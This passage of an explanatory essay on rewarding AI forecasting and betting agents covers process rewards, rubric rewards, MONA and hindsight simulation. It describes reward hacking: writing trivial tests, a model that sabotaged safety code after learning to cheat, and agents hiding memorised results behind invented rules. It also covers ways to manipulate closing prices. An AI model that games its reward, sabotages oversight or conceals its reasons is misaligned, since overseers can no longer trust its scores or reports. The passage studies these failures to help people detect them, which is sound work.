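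A method from robotics shows how luck can inflate the reward for a bad step. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward an action according to how much more often it appeared in successful runs than in failed ones. They prove that this doesn't change which behavior is best, but only if the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. When chance affects the outcome, a bad bet that won once would get the full bonus until it also appeared in a losing run. The method worked well on real robots, where chance plays a limited role, and training was about twice as fast in some tests.

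Oh and colleagues avoid running the agent again by comparing an action's probability under a model trained by reinforcement learning with its probability under the same model before that training. Earlier work showed that this comparison gives the reward for each step if the environment is predictable. If tool results or customers' replies are random, the formula gains a term for the expected change in the situation's value, which can't be calculated from the two models' probabilities alone.

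They prove that the comparison still gives something useful, the advantage:

advantage = *β* × ln(probability after training / probability before training).

Here *β* sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing. If training raised the probability of an action from 10% to 40%, the action's advantage is *β* × ln 4, or about 1.4*β*. This measure, which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage, outperformed purpose-built reward models in tests such as choosing the best of several runs and predicting which runs would fail.

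The formula is exact only if training has found the best possible behavior for its reward, which real training approximates. The progress advantage also reflects any fault in that reward, so if the original training rewarded cheating on tests, cheating will have a positive advantage.

### Rubric rewards for forecasting agents

A developer can avoid using results altogether by rewarding an agent for following a rubric. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, did this with a model of 35 billion parameters. The agent periodically summarizes its evidence and current forecast. Another AI model then grades the segment of work since the last summary, without seeing the result. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 15 criteria, which cover the agent's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. A segment that scores 24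 of the 30 points earns a reward of 0.8, while one with a serious violation, such as an invented fact, earns −1.

The table shows Brier scores at each stage of development, on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket.

| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With the summary tool | not reported | 0.193 |
| After imitating examples of its use | 0.192 | 0.162 |
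| After rubric rewards, using PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric rewards, using GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

Most of the improvement on Polymarket came before the rubric rewards were introduced. If two versions' scores typically differ by 0.1 on a question, the standard error is about 0.009 for Polymarket and 0.007 for ForecastBench. The PPO version's gain of 0.015 on Polymarket could then be luck, while its gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is probably real. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on results, so it can't show whether rubric rewards work better than outcome rewards.

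Chai and colleagues also prove that a rubric reward can move training in the same average direction as a reward based on the final result, with less noise. The rubric reward excludes the variance that remains in the result after each segment, which is also why CLV varies less than profit. But the proof requires the rubric score to equal the expected final reward. Adding up points for good research doesn't ensure that, so a developer would have to check the scores against results.

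They examined 150 runs on 30 questions and found that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They take this as evidence that bad reasoning can't be detected from results. But accuracy would also be similar if the errors on their list did little harm, in which case training the agent to avoid them would not improve its forecasts much. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations. Even if the 150 runs were independent and evenly divided between forecasts with and without errors, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

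*FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents on live questions as the results come in, objects to rubric rewards because they measure the real goal only indirectly. This objection is fair when results are plentiful, but when they take months, a somewhat inaccurate grade today may be more useful.

### When the agent learns to cheat

Outcome rewards are also open to reward hacking, which Anthropic studied in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program early with a code that the testing system counts as success. They then trained the model on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

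The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers asked it to help with a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversations but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It still cheated, but it mostly didn't behave badly in other situations.

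The study shows that an exploitable grade can cause harm beyond poor performance on the task, but not how often this happens by itself, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks.

Step rewards don't prevent reward hacking. When Choudhury kept training an agent against one process reward model, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted reward continued to rise. The agent had moved into situations where the reward model's estimates were wrong. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge in those situations, but the scores all rose together. Retraining the reward model on the agent's new behavior helped.

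### Rewarding each step by an overseer's approval

Some cheating takes more than one step. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the final reward depends on whether the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time if the tests are thorough and always passes if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the final reward, so the agent learns to write trivial tests.

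Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer rates each step by how useful it is likely to be later, and the agent learns from that rating and from any immediate reward:

- ordinary training: credit for a step = immediate reward + later rewards
- MONA: credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

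In the example, an overseer might give thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.3. The agent then gains nothing from making its second step easier, because the pass rate no longer affects the reward for the tests. The agent still earns a reward in the second step for passing the tests, but the tests are now good.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests and then code, much as in the example. In the second, a model handled loan applications and could pass hidden information from one step to the next. The third was a simple grid world in which the agent could interfere with a sensor. Ordinary training led to multi-step cheating, and MONA prevented it without the overseer having to recognize the cheating.

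MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan from its results if the overseer doesn't recognize the plan's value. Suppose an unusual set of tests would help the agent find more mistakes and produce a correct program 80% of the time. If the overseer scores those tests only 0.5, the agent will keep writing conventional tests and succeed 60% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent might have discovered the better approach. The loss depends on how well the overseer can judge a step in advance, so MONA is most attractive when the overseer understands the task and the final measurement is easy to manipulate.

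MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. If an agent can write trivial tests that look thorough, it will earn the overseer's approval for them.

### When feedback before the outcome rewards misleading answers

*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) studies a case in which judging too early causes the problem. Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after reading an answer, when they can judge only how helpful the answer seems.

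Suppose a shopper wants a television with a certain feature and asks a chatbot whether a particular model has it. The product page doesn't say, and half of similar televisions have it. If the chatbot says it doesn't know, the shopper is mildly disappointed and rates the answer 3 out of 5. If it falsely claims to know that the television has the feature, the shopper rates the answer 5. After the purchase, the shopper would rate the misleading answer 5 if the television has the feature and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 3. The honest answer might get 4, because the shopper checked before buying. The misleading answer therefore earns the higher rating when shoppers rate it immediately, but not when they rate it after the purchase.

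Waiting to see how every purchase turns out would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences and show them to the person or model giving the rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, the method left users better off than training on immediate ratings did, while keeping them satisfied. It helped even when the AI system itself simulated the consequences. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

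Hindsight makes the rating depend on luck again, but a developer can average out the luck by simulating the same decision many times. In the example, the rating of the false claim has a standard deviation of 2 points, which averaging 16 simulations reduces to 0.5. The average is an estimate of expected value that the chatbot's persuasive wording can't directly affect. However, if the simulation is wrong, the chatbot may learn to recommend whatever does well in it.

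MONA and hindsight simulation address different failures, though they seem to require opposite approaches. The agent that wrote trivial tests had corrupted the later result, so the developer should not use that result to reward the tests. The chatbot had corrupted the early judgment, while the shopper's later experience was a reliable sign of whether the advice was good. The developer has to determine whether the agent can more easily manipulate the early judgment or the later result.

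### Which fault each method fixes

The methods differ in whether they reduce luck or exploitable error, and several reduce one while adding the other.

| Method | Effect on luck | Effect on exploitable error |
|---|---|---|
| Training on more results | Averages it out slowly | None, and the agent gets more chances to find the fault |
| Subtracting a baseline | Removes part of it | None |
| Rewarding closeness to a market price | Removes the luck in the result | Adds the market's mistakes |
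| Process reward model trained on results | Reduces it if each action appears in many runs | Adds the reward model's mistakes |
| Rubric rewards without the result | Removes the luck in the result | Adds the grader's and the rubric's mistakes |
| MONA | Removes the luck in later steps | Prevents multi-step cheating, but the agent can still fool the overseer |
| Simulated hindsight | Reduces it if the developer averages many simulations | Reduces the reward for false impressions, but adds the simulator's mistakes |

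If luck is the only problem, a developer should start with a baseline and more results, since neither adds a new fault for the agent to exploit. If results are too slow or too few, a price or a rubric is worth the added risk. If the agent is already gaming the reward, reducing the noise in that reward will only help it do so faster.

To catch exploitation of the reward in time, the developer should keep some real results out of training and compare them with the reward as training continues. If the agent is exploiting the reward, the reward will rise while the results stay flat or fall. The check needs fewer results when luck plays little part. Confirming a drop in success from 82% to 70%, as in Choudhury's experiment, takes about 220 runs before the drop and 220 after it at *z* = 3. If a betting agent's edge fell from 5% to zero, confirming it from profits would take about 7,200 even-money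 bets before the fall and 7,200 after it.

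## How an agent can score well without deciding well

It can take thousands of bets for results to expose a misleading grade, so an overseer also needs to know how such grades arise and what evidence they leave. An agent can get a misleading grade without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score. Several kinds of behavior raise a benchmark score without improving judgment.

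### Taking outdated prices

An agent can get a high closing line value (CLV) without forecasting anything. When news moves the odds, some bookmakers react late, and an agent that compares bookmakers can bet at the old odds before they change. Kaunitz and colleagues also compared bookmakers to find out-of-line odds. Their program subtracted 5 percentage points from the probability implied by the average odds, and recommended a bet whenever one bookmaker's odds would still be profitable at that lower probability.

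Suppose the average odds on a home win imply a probability of 50%, or about 46.6% without the bookmaker's margin. The program would bet at odds above 1/0.45, or 2.22. At odds of 2.22, the edge is 0.466 × 2.22 − 1 = 3.5%.

The profit is real, but the skill lies in comparing prices. An overseer can separate this from forecasting by recording the fair probability in the wider market at the moment of the bet. If that probability is *p*, the fair closing probability is *c* and the odds taken are *d*, then

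CLV = (*d* × *p* − 1) + *d* × (*c* − *p*).

The part in brackets is the agent's advantage over the market price when it bet, and the rest comes from the market's later move. For example, a bet at odds of 2.10 has a CLV of 5% if the closing price implies a 50% chance of winning. If other bookmakers already implied 50% when the agent bet, the whole 5% came from an outdated price. If they implied 47.6%, it all came from the later move.

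A developer who wants a good forecaster should reward only the later move. That would be unfair to an agent whose job is to make money, but such an agent may not be able to stake much at outdated prices. When Kaunitz and colleagues tried to bet $50, one bookmaker limited them to $11.11 and another to $10.45. The overseer should therefore weight each bet's CLV by the amount the bookmaker would accept. If a bookmaker would accept $10 on a bet with a CLV of 10% and $50 on a bet with a CLV of 1%, the simple average is 5.5% but the weighted average is 2.5%.

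### Moving the closing price

An agent can also move its benchmark on purpose, sometimes at little cost. Suppose it has placed ten $10 bets on a tennis player at odds of 2.10. Her chance of winning is 47.6%, so the bets break even on average. Minutes before the match, the agent stakes another $2,000 on her at 2.08, which pushes the fair closing probability up to 50%. The ten small bets now have a CLV of 5%, and the large one has a CLV of 4% even though it loses $19 on average.

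Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, tested how far such trades move prices and how long the effect lasts, using the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential election. They made 11 trades worth $3,116 in total, about 2% of all trading, and let a digit of the Dow Jones index decide which candidate to back. They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. The backed candidate's contracts rose in value by an average of 4% within half an hour. Half of the increase disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

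Iowa ran two markets on the election. One paid according to each party's share of the vote, and the other paid on whoever won the most votes. Real news about a candidate should move both. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, the price in the other rose by about 0.5% and soon fell back, which suggests other traders didn't mistake the trades for news. When they traded in both, the effect took about a day to wear off.

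Rhode and Strumpf also studied a suspected real case of price manipulation. In October 2004, a single trader drove the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. The price recovered within minutes. They calculate that a trader who bought the contracts back immediately would have lost over 10% of an investment of about $20,000.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran a laboratory version. Each trader had only part of the information about an asset's value, and some traders earned a bonus for pushing its price up. The others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices remained as accurate as in markets without manipulators. This result calls for some caution because the experiment built on an earlier design by Plott and Sunder, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger repeat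 of their experiment largely failed to reproduce its key findings. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) also presents laboratory evidence against the view that these markets resist manipulation.

The largest field experiment found much longer-lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people traded with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. They traded to raise the price by 5 percentage points in a random third of the markets and lower it by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at the start, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

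These markets were easy to move. They had an average of 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. Even within this group, markets with an above-average number of traders reversed 33% of the change over a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, although that difference is only weakly significant. Traders who can look up another estimate probably rely less on the market price.

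Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Moving the price by 4 points cost $15.72 on average. The gap seemed to close faster than it had with play money, but it was still there six days later.

Even the quick recovery in Iowa would be too slow to protect a closing price. If an agent trades ten minutes before the overseer records the price, the grade will include almost all of a distortion that lasts two hours. Timing the trade is harder if the agent has to make it earlier. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an experiment by Camerer, who placed bets at racetracks and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

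Rewarding an agent for CLV gives it a reason to care about the price itself, as some political bettors do. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more the public trusts a market's forecasts, the more partisans gain by manipulating them. But *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) describes a model in which manipulation can make prices more accurate on average, because informed traders earn more, which leads more people to become informed. Those traders need time to respond, though, and they have little in the last minutes before a match.

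The most direct sign of manipulation is that prices move after the agent's bets and its CLV rises with its stakes. The overseer can also check whether prices moved in a related market where the agent doesn't trade, such as the handicap market on the same match. Banning the agent from the benchmark market is safer, but the most accurate bookmakers are often those that accept winning customers, so a ban may remove the agent's best place to bet.

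Another option is to take the price at a random moment in the last three hours. A distortion that lasts ten minutes then has a 10 in 180 chance of affecting the grade, so a gain of 5 points shrinks to an average of 0.3 points. But an earlier price leaves out late news, such as the lineups that soccer teams announce about an hour before kickoff.

Overseers can also be too suspicious. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), suspicion of manipulation made managers trust the market less and choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

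### Seeking out the benchmark's errors

An agent doesn't have to influence a benchmark to exploit it. It can look for bets that the benchmark overrates. Some of this happens automatically whenever an agent picks the bets with the highest measured edge, because

measured edge = true edge + benchmark error.

A bet can reach the top of the list because it is good, because the benchmark overrates it, or both. Suppose true edges and benchmark errors are independent, follow bell curves around zero and both have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The expected true edge of a bet is then the measured edge multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from true edges:

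6% × 2² / (2² + 2²) = 3%.

When the benchmark estimates a bet's edge at 6%, the true edge is 3% on average, even though the benchmark's errors average to zero over all bets.

The gap widens as the agent considers more bets. The table shows what to expect when it picks the one with the highest measured edge.

| Candidates | Measured edge of the chosen bet | True edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
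| 10 | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.2% | 4.6% |

The true edge is always half the measured edge, so the overstatement grows from 2.2 points with 10 candidates to 4.6 points with 1,000. The extra search is still worthwhile here because the true edge keeps rising.

That changes if the benchmark is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. Suppose a fault in the data adds 20 percentage points to the measured edge of one bet in a hundred. With 10 candidates, the agent usually sees no faulty bets, and the bet it chooses has an average measured edge of about 6% and a true edge of about 2%. With 1,000 candidates, it almost always picks a faulty one. The measured edge rises to about 24%, but the true edge is still about 2%. Training can make this worse, because the agent can learn where the faults occur instead of finding them by chance.

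As in soccer betting, longshots are a likely place for such errors. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied over 300,000 prices on Kalshi, where a winning contract pays $1. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If that loss rate applies to a contract that closes at 5 cents, the contract is worth about 2 cents. An agent that bought it for 4 cents would have a CLV of 0.05/0.04 − 1, or 25%, but a true edge of 0.02/0.04 − 1, or −50%.

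The problem affects much of the market, because about a third of the prices in the study were 10 cents or less. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) found a related pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". An agent could earn CLV by buying "yes" before they do, even if the event is no more likely to happen. Bouchard (2019) found that larger moves between the opening and closing betting lines, which produce the highest CLV, were less accurate on average.

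An agent that exploits these errors will earn its best grades on a few kinds of bets. The overseer can grade longshots separately or correct their prices using past results. The correction needs regular updates, since Bürgi and colleagues see signs that the bias on Kalshi is shrinking. Leaving longshots out is simpler, but it hides any real skill at picking them.

A second benchmark can reveal the selection effect before the results are known. If its errors are unrelated to those of the main benchmark, bets with a 6% edge on the main benchmark will average 3% on the second. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, those bets will average 4.5%, which reveals only half of the overstatement. Grading by the average of several benchmarks also reduces the overstatement. With four independent benchmarks, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 points to 1, and a measured edge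 of 6% implies a true edge of 4.8%. Four independent benchmarks are hard to find, though, because bookmakers copy each other and AI models make similar forecasts.

### Copying the benchmark

An agent rewarded for estimates close to the closing price can score well by repeating the current price and ignoring evidence the market will never take into account.

Rewarding CLV avoids this problem but can still discourage original research. Suppose an agent can either look for lineup news that will reach the market an hour later or study how travel tires players, which the market odds don't reflect. The news gives it an edge of 3%, all of which appears as CLV. The travel research gives it an edge of 8% but a CLV of zero. Training on CLV will favor looking for news, although the travel research is more profitable.

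Copying also weakens the benchmark. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a rich trader with a mistaken opinion distorted prices more, and for longer, when other traders followed the crowd. Something similar could happen if many AI agents learned to repeat the same price.

The overseer can detect copying by hiding the odds and checking whether the agent's forecasts get much worse. An agent has to see some odds to bet, so the overseer can ask for a forecast first, then show the odds and let the agent revise its forecast. Keeping the odds hidden throughout would be too strict, because combining the market's estimate with one's own is often good judgment.

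To reward original information, the overseer has to bring back results. One way is to score each forecast by how much it improves on the market:

score = (market probability − result)² − (agent's probability − result)².

The result counts as 1 or 0, and repeating the market price always scores zero. If the true chance is 58% and the market says 50%, a forecast of 58% scores 0.08², or 0.0064, on average. But individual scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.079, so it takes about 1,400 such forecasts to confirm the improvement at *z* = 3.

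### Knowing the answer

An agent tested on past events may already know what happened. In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues had models bet on matches from the 2023/24 season, which ended before the models' training data did. A model might remember the result of a match, or only something general about the season, such as which team won the league. To keep models from looking up results, the researchers cut off internet access. They also told the models to bet by fixed rules rather than intuition, and warned that any model that didn't would be banned from betting and lose its bankroll.

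In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City and noted that this suggested betting on a City win and many goals. It then decided it had to rely on a forecasting model and followed that model's recommendations instead.

Grady and colleagues warn that a future agent might use such knowledge without admitting it. It could look for a rule that happens to favor Manchester City and then cite the rule as its reason. They would expect such an agent to keep changing its rules to suit the upcoming matches. They saw no sign of this, and most of the models rarely changed their strategies.

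Knowledge about the season as a whole would be harder to detect, because an agent could exploit it with a single choice at the start. The 2023/24 season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws, compared with the usual 97. Forecasting models for soccer usually include an adjustment that makes draws more likely. An agent that knew draws were rarer that season could leave this adjustment out, and its program would look like an ordinary, slightly simplified forecasting model.

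A rough calculation shows how much such knowledge could be worth. Under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, an average of 2.67 goals per match gives a 50% chance of three or more goals, and an average of 3.28 gives 64%. If the bookmaker had priced every match by the historical average and added its 5.3% margin, the odds on three or more goals would have been about 1.90. Betting on that outcome in every match would have made a profit of 0.64 × 1.90 − 1, or about 21%. Real bookmakers adjust their odds for the teams and the season so far, so the actual gain would be smaller.

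Grady and colleagues take the models' poor results as evidence that they were not using hidden knowledge effectively. This is reasonable for the overall results, but memory could still have influenced a few bets. CLV wouldn't solve the problem either, because the training data may include the closing odds as well as the results. An agent that remembers which prices fell can get an excellent CLV on past matches.

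The overseer can require the agent to submit its program before the season starts and explain every later change, which makes match-by-match adjustments easier to spot. The overseer has to test the agent on events after its training to catch knowledge built in at the start. A program that did well in 2023/24 only because it expected many goals should lose that advantage in a new season. Grady and colleagues plan a live version of KellyBench once models start to do well. But a season lasts about nine months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

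### Writing for the rubric

When the benchmark is a rubric, an agent can earn points by producing work that looks right. Some runs in KellyBench show how this could happen, although the models had not seen the rubric and were not trying to exploit it. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own strategy, all correctly blaming its losses on assuming too many draws and overrating home advantage, but it never fixed the problem. In another, Kimi K2.5 wrote six final summaries of a season that was still in progress. A grader who read only these documents could grade the runs too generously.

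The overseer can avoid this by grading what the agent did. For Claude Opus 4.6's bet on Burnley, for example, the Kelly formula gives

(0.401 × 8.00 − 1) / (8.00 − 1) = 31.5% of the bankroll.

Claude's £17 stake was about a quarter of that, so Claude deserved full points for cautious staking, even though the bet was terrible.

Scores become less informative once agents know the criteria. When Claude saw the KellyBench rubric, its score roughly doubled, but its returns didn't clearly improve. An overseer can keep some criteria secret and compare the agent's scores on the known and secret criteria. If training raises the score on the known criteria from 30% to 80% but on the secret ones only from 30% to 35%, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the rubric rather than to make better decisions. The overseer can't use the secret criteria in training, so experts need to write more criteria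 than training alone would require.

### Comparing selected and random decisions

All of these methods can miss a fault nobody has thought of, so the overseer still has to compare grades with results occasionally. If the benchmark puts an agent's average edge at 6% and the true edge is 3%, confirming the difference at *z* = 3 takes about 10,000 even-money bets. The comparison needs fewer bets if it uses those with the highest grades, where the selection effect is largest. It takes about 4,300 for bets like those chosen from 1,000 candidates, which have a measured edge of 9.2% and a true edge of 4.6%.

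A shortfall can mean either that the benchmark has become less accurate overall or that the agent is picking cases where the benchmark is wrong. To tell these apart, the overseer can apply the same benchmark to random bets. In Kaunitz and colleagues' ten-year simulation, the strategy's bets won 1.5 percentage points less often than the average odds implied, but random bets won 38.9% of the time, exactly as expected. The benchmark was accurate overall but too optimistic about the bets the strategy selected.

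In their six-month simulation, selected and random bets both won slightly more often than expected, so selection did no visible harm. Random bets add little work to the check, because the overseer doesn't have to place them and can use every past match with recorded odds and a recorded result.
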